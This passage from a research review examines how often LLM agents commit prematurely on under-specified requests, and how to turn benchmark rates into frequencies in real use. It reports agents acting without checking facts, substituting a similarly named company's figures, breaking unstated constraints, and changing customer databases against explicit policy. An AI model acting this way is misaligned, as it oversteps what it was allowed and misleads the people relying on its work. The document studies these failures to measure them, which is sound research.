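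Agents that finished looking for the information they needed generally acted correctly, with success rates of 93% to 100% in nine of the ten pairings. The automatic scoring also seems fairly reliable. Human reviewers audited 300 runs and disagreed with its verdict on whether an action had enough support in 5 of them. Whether each required check was worth making is still debatable, since the researchers wrote the requirements. In a separate review of 120 cases, two annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a requirement was necessary.

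A smaller experiment comes closer to premature commitment in the main sense. In 43 of the tasks, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable, so the agent could not check the fact and should have held off. The three model and harness pairings tested still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. Oddly, the agents acted less often, in 6 to 10 of the 43 tasks, when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory. They seem to have treated the unsupported claim as more reason for doubt than the missing record alone.

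### Where the studies agree and where they differ

In every one of these experiments, agents often went ahead without information they needed, when they could have obtained it or should have stopped. The most common reason seems to be that they did not notice they should ask. This is consistent with the low blocker recall on HiL-Bench and with the agents in Ambig-SWE that treated a bare summary like a complete issue. But an agent can also notice a gap and then drop the question, as Opus 4.8 did with its own list, or work in a harness that makes asking difficult. A count of runs without questions does not distinguish between these causes.

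*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that write long research reports, separates three responses: the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised the problem. The asking rates from LHAW and Ambig-SWE combine the last two, so they also don't show how many agents handled the gap acceptably without asking.

How often agents ask for missing information varies widely with the model, the harness and the prompt, and these factors interact. A stronger instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4, had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder and made Llama ask about nearly everything. Requiring agents to ask greatly changed Codex's behavior but had little effect on Claude Code. *AM-Bench* also reports that clarification rates vary substantially between harnesses. It projects that answers would turn the 12.5-point disadvantage of missing goals into a 5-point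 advantage, but this estimate does not come from runs in which agents received the answers. A figure such as "Claude asks 73% of the time" means very little without the harness, the instructions and the kind of task.

Newer versions have replaced nearly all of the models in these studies. Ambig-SWE tested the oldest models, the best of which was Claude Sonnet 4. LHAW tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, HiL-Bench tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and HiL-Dynamics tested Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, all of which are several releases behind. Even the October studies used Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have since replaced.

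The newest models still ask rarely in at least one setting. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personas. Users left out requirements mostly when they wanted information, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of those cases (23.0% and 11.8%). The same two models score around 60% or higher on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, where the prompt explicitly tells them to ask. Agents asked 609 questions across all models and tasks in PersonaCUABench, but only 24% were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already stated. One agent reasonably asked which year the user meant, but the answers didn't help because all four personas said 2025 or 2026 and the website had data only for 2024. The agent could probably have found this out by checking the website before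 it asked.

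## What can small diagnostic studies establish?

A diagnostic study is a controlled study that tests whether, when or why a failure occurs, not how common it is in use. Even a single run in which an agent deletes the wrong database on a guess proves that the agent can do this. Twenty tasks, each run once with a warning in the prompt and once without, may be enough to show that the warning helps if the effect is large. Researchers also use small studies to check a measure, such as whether a confidence score drops when an instruction is unclear. These uses don't require tasks that are typical of real work, but estimating how often agents fail in use does.

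### A confidence threshold in a grid world

*Risk-Controlled Commitment in Instruction-Following Agents*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies premature commitment in about the simplest setting possible. A language model turns each instruction into a goal for an agent in a symbolic grid world. Some instructions are normal, and the agent should decline to act on the rest, which are ambiguous, conflicting, invalid or empty. Three locally run models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, handled normal instructions reliably but made wrong commitments on the unclear ones, at rates that differed between models. These results are enough to show that a model can be dependable on clear instructions and still act when it shouldn't.

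The study also tested a safeguard that let the agent act only when the model's confidence in the goal exceeded a threshold. A high threshold prevents wrong commitments but also blocks many normal instructions. Coverage is the share of normal instructions that the agent still carries out. To choose the threshold, the researchers tested every candidate from a fixed list on a calibration set and computed an upper confidence bound on the rate of wrong commitments, meaning the highest true rate plausibly consistent with the results. Among the thresholds with a bound below 5%, they chose the one with the most coverage.

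The bound makes the rule stricter than it sounds. Suppose the calibration set has 200 unclear instructions and the researchers use a 95% bound. A threshold that lets 8 of them through has an observed rate of 4%, which is under the target, but it fails because its upper bound is about 7%. A threshold that lets 4 through has an upper bound of about 4.5% and passes.

On new random seeds, the chosen thresholds kept wrong commitments below 5% for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Llama's result could be partly bad luck, since a 95% bound is sometimes wrong, and picking the best performer from a list tends to favour thresholds that were lucky on the calibration set. It still shows that passing the calibration test doesn't guarantee the target, even in the same artificial world. The successes with Gemma and Qwen support the narrower conclusion that the rule can work for instructions of these five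 kinds.

In a further comparison, a controller that consulted the language model at every step used orders of magnitude more tokens but was no better at deciding when to act. However, this controller had no rule for declining to act, so the comparison shows only that extra computation didn't help by itself.

### A measure of whether an agent has settled

Mehta's study, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, mainly tests a measurement method. Mehta wanted to find out whether a model's internal states show, before a run ends, that the model has settled on an interpretation. Llama 3.1 70B answered 100 questions by searching for and retrieving documents, with 10 runs per question. At the fourth step of each run, Mehta recorded the hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the model computes from the text so far. Mehta then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of runs on the same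 question, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction, and averaged it over the pairs. A high average means that separate runs have reached nearly the same internal state.

Mehta compared this average with how much the agent's number of steps varied, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The correlation was −0.35, so questions with more similar hidden states tended to have more consistent runs. This is a moderate correlation, with similarity accounting for about 12% of the variation between questions (0.35 squared). Mehta found it by scanning 66 combinations of step and layer. Searching that many combinations can easily produce a false pattern, so Mehta corrected for their number and repeated the study on two other models and a second set of questions. The correlation was negative each time, although the best layer and step changed.

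Mehta also trained a classifier to pick out the questions with inconsistent runs while the runs were still in progress. Using only the first four steps of three runs, it had an AUROC of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen inconsistent question above a randomly chosen consistent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The task was fairly easy, because Mehta included only the most consistent fifth and the least consistent fifth of the questions.

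A more serious difficulty is that runs which retrieve the same documents contain similar text, which alone could make both their hidden states and their behaviour more alike, whether or not the model has settled on anything. Mehta found that overlap in the retrieved text predicted consistency better than the hidden states did (a correlation of −0.63), and that accounting for this overlap made the association between hidden states and consistency disappear. Another of Mehta's experiments also suggests that hidden-state similarity partly reflects shared text. Adding a neutral filler message at step 3 raised the similarity from 0.92 to 0.98, yet the runs became, if anything, more variable.

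The measure also detects stability without distinguishing a right interpretation from a wrong one. The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions and practically zero on hard ones, and hidden states were about as similar on questions the agent got consistently wrong as on those it got consistently right. The experiments didn't directly show premature commitment, in which an agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its path. The 0.81 is therefore not the accuracy with which the measure detects premature commitment.

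### The same information in a different order

A controlled comparison can also isolate a cause. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem about a failed rollout, the assistant adds the root causes but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation. The researchers call such leftovers contamination by the old hypothesis.

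To test whether an early guess does lasting damage, the study used 290 generated writing, planning and coding tasks and varied when the clarifying information arrived. The table gives the share of final answers that satisfied the clarified request.

| Version of the task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

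The last two versions contain equivalent information, so missing information can't explain the gap of 7 to 10 points between them. The comparison is also fairly robust to flaws that would distort the individual percentages. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own. If it was equally lenient with every version, all six percentages are too high but the gaps may be about right.

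So order matters, but the result doesn't establish why. Lin and colleagues believe the model holds on to its first interpretation, but it may simply be sensitive to where information appears in a conversation. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. Their comparison of coding and writing tasks is even weaker evidence. Coding answers showed about twice as much contamination as writing answers, perhaps because early assumptions become built into a program's structure, but the tasks also differ in many other ways, including difficulty.

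Lin and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by telling the model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and start again. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell to zero. The percentages would fit 7 and 11 successes in 40 trials per condition, a difference that chance could easily produce. They describe these experiments as small checks.

In another test, a model that answered directly committed to a wrong reading 42.5% of the time. When told to ask for clarification if it was uncertain, it asked every time and never committed to a wrong reading. But every task in the collection was ambiguous by design, so a model that asked indiscriminately would have done equally well. All of these tasks were conversations without tools, so although they show how a wrong reading can survive a correction, they can't establish how often one leads an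 agent to take a consequential action.

### Reading 900 trajectories

Researchers have to discover a failure before they can design an experiment around it, and reading trajectories is a good way to find one. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) reviewed 900 trajectories by hand. They covered three models (Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1) on ten scenarios involving files, text, spreadsheets and databases, with 30 randomly chosen trials for each combination. Roig noted patterns as they appeared instead of starting with fixed categories. The four recurring patterns were acting without checking the facts, replacing something missing with a plausible substitute, being distracted by irrelevant data, and breaking down under a heavy load.

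The first pattern can occur even when the final answer is correct. In one database scenario, Granite answered correctly in 13 of 30 trials, but even in those it began by guessing table names. It would query a table called "orders", get an error because the real name was "enterprise_orders", and only then list the tables. Counting wrong answers would therefore miss many of the guesses. Most of these guesses would not count as premature commitment in the main sense, since the agent could look up the names and a rejected query does no damage.

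The substitutions come closer to premature commitment. When asked for figures about a company that was not in the database, DeepSeek and Llama sometimes noticed it was missing and used a company with a similar name. The expected answer was 0. The task design partly explains the error, because Roig stated that convention only in an easier version of the scenario, and the agent had no user to ask. But reporting another company's figures was still a poor guess, and it could badly mislead a business that relied on them.

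The easier versions also provide some evidence about causes. Granite's score rose from 13 to 30 out of 30 when its instructions included inspecting the database's structure first. DeepSeek's average on a harder scenario rose from 52.9% to 87.5% with a hint to inspect the structure and to answer 0 for a missing company. According to Roig, the hint eliminated guessing about the structure and almost eliminated confusion over missing companies. Because the hint changed two things at once, the rise doesn't show how much each contributed.

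### What small numbers do to a rate

Roig's data also show how much small samples can vary. DeepSeek attempted the harder scenario in eight batches of 30 trials, with the same instructions and settings. It succeeded 12 times in the worst batch and 20 times in the best. Someone who had seen only one batch might have reported a success rate of 40% or 67% for the same agent. The spread is about what chance alone would produce.

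A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. For a proportion from a small sample, the Wilson interval is a good choice. If a share *p* of *n* independent trials fail, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval contains every true failure rate that would put the observed share within 1.96 standard errors. With 14 failures in 20 trials, *p* is 0.7 and the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The agent might fail slightly less than half the time or in more than five cases out of six. Reporting "70%" without the interval suggests far more precision than 20 trials can provide.

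Zero failures can be even more misleading. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. An agent that never commits prematurely in 20 trials could still do so up to about 15% of the time, and lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If Lin and colleagues did use 40 trials, their finding of zero contamination is compatible with a true rate as high as 7.5%. For the same reason, no threshold for the grid-world rule can meet a 5% target with a 95% bound on fewer than 59 unclear instructions, even if the agent makes no mistakes.

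A small study can also fail to detect a remedy that works. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) gives an example involving methods that check an agent's proposed answer and may replace it. Such a method can improve the result only on tasks that the agent would otherwise get wrong. In one test set it could correct at most four errors, but the statistical test needed at least six changed outcomes to give a significant result, so even a perfect method would have failed the test. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level would require six because, if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, five changes would all go the same way about 6% of the time, and six about 3%.

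### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

All these calculations assume independent trials. Running each task several times is an easy way to get more trials, but the runs share whatever makes that task easy or hard. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and fails in 140 of the 200 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 63% to 76%. But if the agent failed every run of 14 tasks and no run of the other 6, the repeats add no information about how it would do on other tasks. The evidence is still 14 failures in 20, with an interval of 48% to 85%.

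Real results are often close to this extreme. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 83 tasks in none of its runs and 10 in all of them, leaving 35 with mixed results. In Mehta's study, 64 of the 100 questions were answered correctly in all ten runs and 23 in none.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average failure rate is

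(*τ*² + *w*/*N*)/*M*

where *τ*² is the variance of the true failure rate from task to task and *w* is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the *w* term. More tasks shrink both. The *τ*² term drops out only if the researcher wants to know the average on those particular tasks and makes no claim about any others.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes this split with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance due to differences between tasks. If that share is one half, 200 runs on 20 tasks give about as much information as 36 single runs on different tasks. More runs on the same 20 tasks could never give more information than 40 single runs on different tasks.

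In the coding agent's results, variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance. A batch of 512 runs, four on each of 128 tasks, measured performance on those tasks with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If the 128 tasks were a random sample from a wider population, the standard error for that population would be about 3 points by Milletarì and Kundu's formula. Treating the runs as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the 128 tasks and too low for the wider population.

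In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two older OpenAI models each attempted 90 customer-service tasks three times, for 540 runs without added safeguards. In 60 of these runs (11.1%), the agent changed a database when the task called for no change. Im calls this premature commitment, although it often means breaking an explicit policy rather than guessing at missing information. Treating the runs as independent would give an interval of about 9% to 14%. Im properly allows for the similarity between runs of the same task, which gives an interval about twice as wide, from 6.1% to 16.5%.

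Repeated runs can still show whether an agent fails a given task every time or only occasionally, and they help in comparing two agents on the same tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that about 9 runs per agent are needed to reliably detect a difference of 2 percentage points, and 36 for a difference of 1 point.

### What a larger sample of invented tasks adds

Unlike repeated runs of the same tasks, new tasks narrow the interval. An agent that fails 140 of 200 different tasks has an interval of 63% to 76%, and 1,400 failures in 2,000 would narrow it to about 68% to 72%. But the interval accounts only for chance in which tasks the researchers drew from their source, not for the possibility that the source produces the wrong kinds of task, or the right kinds in the wrong proportions.

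Im's results show how much the mix of tasks can matter. The unwanted changes occurred in 19.3% of runs on airline tasks and 0.8% of runs on retail tasks. The overall figure was 11.1% because the test set had 50 airline tasks and 40 retail ones. Testing ten times as many tasks in the same ratio would make the interval much narrower but leave the figure roughly the same. A company with nine retail requests for every airline request would have a rate below 3%, even if each kind of request were as hard as in the test.

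Most tests of under-specified tasks can't show how common or serious gaps are in real requests, because the tests' designers decide both. Pu and colleagues, for example, chose the mix of critical and harmless gaps in LHAW. Testing an agent on ten thousand generated requests, each with a fact removed, would give a very precise failure rate for requests of that kind, but wouldn't show how many real requests have such a gap.

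## Why is a failure rate in a test not a frequency in use?

To turn a test result into a frequency, one has to know how often the situation in the test arises. Let *E* be the share of real requests that contain a consequential gap. Let *C* be the share of those requests on which the agent takes a consequential action without resolving the gap, and *W* the share of those guesses that prove wrong. The prevalence of premature commitment is then

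*E* × *C*

and the rate of wrong results that follow from it is

*E* × *C* × *W*

Both formulas are exact because each share is a fraction of the cases left by the previous one. But all three shares must be for the same requests and the same agent, and use the same definition of a gap.

If every task in a test has a gap, *E* is 1. Many such tests also push *W* close to 1, as HiL-Bench does by keeping only tasks on which guessing rarely works. These tests then estimate only *C*, and only for their own tasks, harness and simulated user.

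How often an agent commits prematurely in use depends heavily on *E*, the share of requests with a consequential gap, as well as on *C*, the share of those requests on which the agent guesses. For example, if *E* is 10% and *C* is 30%, the agent commits prematurely on 3% of requests. If *E* is 40% and *C* is 70%, it does so on 28%. If half the guesses prove wrong, the rate of wrong results is 1.5% in the first case and 14% in the second. Even if a test correctly measures *C* as 70%, the rate of premature commitment in use could be 0.7% (if *E* is 1%) or 35% (if *E* is 50%).

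*C* also depends on how researchers count an agent that states an assumption and carries on. Suppose that out of 100 gaps, an agent asks about 20, states an assumption on 30 and says nothing about 50. *C* is 80% if only a question counts as resolving the gap, and 50% if a visible, easily corrected assumption counts too. People can apply this distinction fairly reliably. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, a judge model sorted about 192 responses into the three groups, and its labels agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is complete agreement.

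Scores for coding ability have a similar problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agents' code changes that had passed a popular benchmark. A score of 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how many real problems the agents would fix acceptably. METR, which evaluates AI systems, notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, so the finding doesn't set a limit on what the agents can do.

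### What the request leaves out

How often an agent guesses depends on the kind of information it lacks. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, in 15.6% when context such as the right data source was missing, and in 4.9% when a constraint was missing. An agent can't do much without a goal, but a task with an unstated constraint looks complete. Agents finished 77.5% of the tasks with a missing constraint, about the same share as with full instructions, and every finished run broke the unstated constraint. A test in which most tasks lack a constraint would probably give a much higher *C* than one in which most tasks lack a goal.

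Real users may also leave out different information than researchers remove. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their machine-written summaries with problem reports that human annotators had judged unclear. The reports, called issues, came from GitHub, a website where developers share code. They contained more code, error messages, file names, links and half-finished sentences than the summaries did. An agent therefore tends to have more clues when a real user leaves something out, which could improve its guesses. But a page of error messages can also make a request look complete when the developer hasn't said what they want.

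Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't run agents on the naturally unclear issues because there were no verified complete versions to compare them with. Most attempts to measure *C* on real requests will have this problem. When a user leaves out a fact, often only the user knows the right answer, and sometimes the user doesn't know it either, whereas a researcher who removes a fact from a task knows what it was.

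Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much the choice of missing facts can affect success rates. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 GitHub problems to include only what developers usually tell an agent, in most cases a bare statement of the problem. Average success across seven models fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used instructions that covered at most two of a task's five requirements. The success rates of eight leading models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

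In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that builds what the owner asked for will charge customers twice. The agent could have learned this from the logs, but not from the owner, who didn't know. Most of the GitHub problems, by contrast, apparently remained solvable from the code and a short description. Both benchmarks measure whether agents fail to look for missing information more than whether they fail to ask for it, but the models and scoring differ, so the two drops aren't estimates of the same thing. Both research groups started from the observation that real instructions are incomplete, yet one found a modest drop and the other an enormous one.

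### What the agent can find for itself

An agent in a real project can often read guidelines, old conversations and other earlier work, and some products store the user's preferences. Tests of whether an agent asks questions tend to remove these sources deliberately. A gap that the available files can fill isn't consequential, so good records lower *E*. They also change *C*, because the remaining gaps are the ones no record covers.

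An estimate of *E* can also go out of date because models improve, even if users keep writing the same requests. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, agents could ask the simulated user which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 resolved 59.5% of issues when it got this information and 37.9% when it didn't. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 46.6% and 43.8%. The agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Still, the most likely explanation is that Sonnet 4 was better at finding the files itself, so the missing information affected its results less.

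Extra context can also mislead an agent. A memory that the user likes page buttons may come from a different project, and a guidelines file may be two years old. An agent that finds such a record has a reason to stop looking and may be more confident than one that found nothing, as Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be after its extra reading about the database.

### What a question costs a real user

Simulated users usually reply at once, never get annoyed and know the answer, whereas real users may take an hour, misread the question or close the window. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues tested ways to make chatbots ask more questions, and acknowledge that their simulations assume users who tolerate questions and answer truthfully. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated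 more than 200,000 conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece. Average performance was 65%, compared with 90% when the model got the whole task at the start. The team expects a larger loss in real conversations, because the simulated user always supplied enough information in the end and rarely went off topic.

That argument is plausible for success rates but applies less well to premature commitment. When answers are slow or unreliable, asking is less useful, so some gaps no longer justify a question and are no longer in *E*. Agents then guess more often, and guessing is more often the right decision, so the number of wrong results can rise while the number of premature commitments falls.

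A user who is watching can also prevent a failure that a test would record. Suppose an agent announces that it will build infinite scroll, and the developer, without being asked, types "no, page buttons" before the agent has changed anything. In a test where the simulated user only answers questions, the same agent would have built infinite scroll and failed.

### Agents working alone

An agent that runs overnight or on a schedule has no user present to correct it, and it could easily do worse than in a test with a simulated user. Nobody will answer its questions before morning, and the harness may not give it a way to ask. The agent can do the parts that don't depend on the missing information, stop, or guess. If it guesses at the fifth step, it may build two hundred more steps on that guess before anyone sees the result, so a mistake can do more damage and the agent has more chances to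 make one.

The way operators judge unattended agents could make this worse. In *AM-Bench*, nobody answered the agents' questions, and when the goal was missing, 95.2% of the runs that contained a question ended without success. Asking was often the right thing to do, but an operator who counts finished jobs would record nearly all of those runs as failures. The obvious response is to tell agents never to stop and ask, which would remove these failures from the operator's figures but lead agents to guess the missing goal in some of the runs.

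However, people often automate a job after doing it many times by hand, and by then they have fixed most of the gaps in its instructions. The instructions for a nightly report that has run for six months probably have fewer consequential gaps than a new request typed in a hurry. An unattended agent could therefore have a high *C* and a low *E*. Without data on both, it is hard to say how its prevalence compares with an attended agent's.

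### Harnesses and familiar tests

The harness and its instructions can change how often the same model asks for clarification, as they did in Trinh and colleagues' runs with commercial products. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three harnesses, averaged over six kinds of incomplete task. Real products may also have safeguards that a test environment lacks. If a product requires approval before every deletion, the user may catch a wrong guess even when the model did not identify it as a guess.

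A model might also behave differently because a task looks like a test. A familiar benchmark problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, and a program grades the result, so a model that has seen many such problems in training has little reason to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw something like this in Qwen 3 Coder. After the simulated user had told it which files to change, it searched the code for the same information anyway, as if following a fixed routine for that type of problem. It resolved 40.2% of the issues where it had the file locations and 47.6% of those where it didn't. A model with this habit might ask more in real use than in the test. A model might also ask less in real use, because a tool labelled "ask the user" and a prompt about missing details strongly suggest during the test that somebody is checking whether the agent asks.

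Familiarity also affects *W*. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) warns that models have probably seen the benchmark's public code during training. A model that seems to guess a missing detail may therefore be remembering it, which it could not do with a company's private code.

### How often are real requests unclear?

Researchers have measured how often chat messages, GitHub issues and requests to coding agents are missing information. Their figures range from about 11% to 88%, largely because they counted different things.

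An early estimate comes from Herlihy and colleagues, who in 2024 used GPT-4 to label 600 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations written by volunteers. They called a message critically under-specified if it left out an important factor without which a good response would be difficult. One example reads, "A friend of mine barely talks to me anymore and I don't know why." GPT-4 put 142 messages (23.7%) in this class. The definition is close to that of a consequential gap, but it leaves out the burden of asking. It also concerns answers rather than actions, and someone who gets a poor answer about a friendship can add the missing details.

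GPT-4's labels were also rather unreliable. Herlihy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,200 invented requests for films, gifts and plants, knowing how many details each one revealed. It found only 28 of the 202 critical cases, so the true share among the volunteers' messages could be well above 23.7%. But their rule counted every request that revealed at most one of four details as critical. That included film requests that named only the genre, which many people would consider enough information for a recommendation. The sample of volunteers' messages also excluded those in other languages and those of one or two words. Herlihy and colleagues suspect that novices leave out more than OpenAssistant's contributors, many of whom had experience of writing prompts.

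*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a broader definition, which counts a message as underspecified if it lacks the detail needed for a concrete answer. By this definition, GPT-4o labelled more than 75% of 500 English messages to ChatGPT as underspecified. Most requests for a poem or a list of ideas would probably qualify, although few users would want a question first. Multiplying this 75% by a *C* from HiL-Bench would not give a rate for any real population, because HiL-Bench includes only gaps that ruin the result.

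Some of the missing information is elsewhere in the conversation. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a WhatsApp chatbot, found that about 22% of the messages people typed freely needed additional context, and that 9% depended on something the user said earlier in the session. A chatbot that can read the earlier messages has the context for that 9%. In a separate count of questions, 11% were ambiguous because of spelling errors or insufficient context. These were mostly questions to a chatbot, many of them about health, so they are weak evidence about requests to act.

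GitHub issues are closer to the work that coding agents do. For OpenAI's 2024 review, 93 software developers examined 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported issues that were later fixed. In one problem, the description left it unclear whether a function's behaviour was a fault or intended. Three developers rated each description from 0 to 3 for how under-specified it was, and OpenAI kept the highest rating. Of the descriptions, 38.3% scored 2 or 3, meaning they were too unclear for a fair test.

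Keeping the harshest of the three developers' ratings makes the share of flagged issues larger. The average developer would have flagged 38.3% of the issues if all three had always agreed, but only about 13% if no two had ever flagged the same issue. OpenAI calls the filtering "overzealous", which was acceptable because the aim was a clean benchmark, not an estimate. The standard was also specific to testing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that a vague description could have several valid interpretations while the benchmark's tests covered only one. A real maintainer might have accepted any of those interpretations.

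People wrote these issues for other developers, who could reply with questions. The issues all came from 12 open-source Python projects and had a fix, so reports too confusing for anyone to act on are missing.

Developers seem to leave out more when they write to a model than when they write to people. Kim and colleagues took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public dataset of more than 6,000 sessions with coding agents, and kept 718 that a person had written and that asked for real work. In 88% of them, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the problems in two versions of SWE-bench. Only 5% of the requests gave the desired behaviour or the reason for a new feature.

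But that 88% measures brevity, and most of what the developers left out apparently mattered little, since success fell only slightly when Kim and colleagues shortened the benchmark problems in the same way. In their controlled comparisons, adding the desired behaviour to a bug report raised success by 8 percentage points, while adding the steps to reproduce the bug or details of the computer made no measurable difference. Kim and colleagues also discarded requests that contained pasted output from another model. Some developers have a model write a detailed plan and then give it to the agent, so the remaining requests are probably less detailed than those in real use.

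Liu and colleagues come closest to measuring *E* for coding agents. Human annotators read 100 randomly chosen sessions from the same dataset and judged whether the first instruction covered everything that later proved necessary. In 56% of sessions it didn't (95% interval about 46% to 65%). Of the useful requirements that developers added later, the annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% from the project or from earlier results. Many of the incomplete instructions may therefore have had no consequential gap, or only gaps that the agent could have filled by reading more. Some of the remaining requirements may be things that developers wanted only after seeing the agent's work.

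The 56% figure also applies to whole sessions, which averaged 17 user messages. A session is much more likely than a single request to contain at least one gap, so the formula can't combine this figure with a *C* measured per request.

The outcome of the work is not a reliable guide to which gaps matter. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) studied developers' ChatGPT conversations linked to GitHub issues. Of 849 prompts about issues that had since been closed, 107 (12.6%) had a gap. There were fewer prompts about issues still open, and 262 of them (more than 30%) lacked context. Missing context may have kept those issues from being solved, but hard problems are also both harder to describe and slower to close. ChatGPT also couldn't look through the project as an agent can, so an agent would have access to much of the context that developers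 didn't paste in.

All of these populations have large gaps. The SWE-chat sessions are public, and Tang and colleagues caution that their own collection of openly logged sessions over-represents early adopters and leaves out private and company projects. None of the studies covers agents that send email, buy things or manage records, where a wrong guess is more likely to be irreversible. This evidence is compatible with the 10% to 40% range for *E* in the illustration above, but also with values well outside that range.

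### Matching the mix of gaps

Even without a good figure for *E*, researchers can make a test's *C* more relevant by adjusting it to the gaps that occur in use. They sort the gaps into kinds and take the failure rate for each kind from the test. They then weight each rate by that kind's share of the consequential gaps in real requests:

*C* in use = *s*₁*C*₁ + *s*₂*C*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*C*ₖ

Here *C*₁ is the rate at which the agent guesses on the first kind of gap in the test, *s*₁ is that kind's share in real use, and the shares add up to 1. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

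| Kind of gap | Rate of guessing in the test | Share of gaps in the test | Share of gaps in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated constraint | 90% | one third | 5% |
| Missing input | 60% | one third | 15% |
| Unclear goal | 15% | one third | 80% |

The test's failure rate is the plain average of the three rates, 55%. Weighted by the real shares, the rate is 0.05 × 90% + 0.15 × 60% + 0.80 × 15% = 25.5%. The agent behaves the same way in both calculations, and only the mix of gaps differs.

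Rates from real tests may vary less between kinds of gap. In *AM-Bench*, agents did not ask in 95.1% of runs with a missing constraint, 84.4% with missing context and 68.2% with a missing goal. The plain average is 82.6%. It would be 72.0% with the weights in the table, and 92.2% if they were reversed so that constraints made up 80% of the gaps. A fourfold uncertainty about *E* matters far more than this choice of weights. These rates also overstate premature commitment, because they count every run in which the agent did not ask. In 40% of the missing-goal runs for one pairing of model and harness, the agent did not ask a question, finish the task or break a rule.

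Researchers can also match the mix of requests to real use in advance. Kim and colleagues did this when they chose one version of each problem for their benchmark. Among bug reports, 74% give only the problem and 26% add a few other details, in line with the proportions in SWE-chat. The average length is 1,417 characters, compared with 1,427 for the real requests. However, they matched only the information and writing style. The problems still come from SWE-bench, and a developer who writes a one-line request may be asking for something much simpler than a typical GitHub issue.

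Reweighting works only if the kinds capture whatever makes the agent guess more or less often. Suppose half the unclear goals in the test involve an irreversible step, where the agent guesses 5% of the time, and half involve an easily reversed one, where it guesses 25% of the time. The average is the 15% in the table. If 95% of the unclear goals in use involve easily reversed steps, the agent guesses on 24% of unclear goals there, and the overall rate is 32.7% instead of 25.5%. Finer categories would fix this, but each one needs enough test tasks and a reliable estimate of its share in use.

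Every kind of gap that occurs in use must also appear in the test. If a fifth of the real gaps are of a kind that nobody tested, and the rate for the rest is 25.5%, the overall rate could be between 20.4% and 40.4%. The overall rate can also be uncertain if a kind of gap is rare in the test but common in use. With only 20 tasks on unclear goals and 3 guesses among them, the 95% interval for that rate is about 5% to 36%. Unclear goals make up 80% of the gaps in use, so the overall rate could be between about 18% and 42%, even if the other two rates are exactly right.

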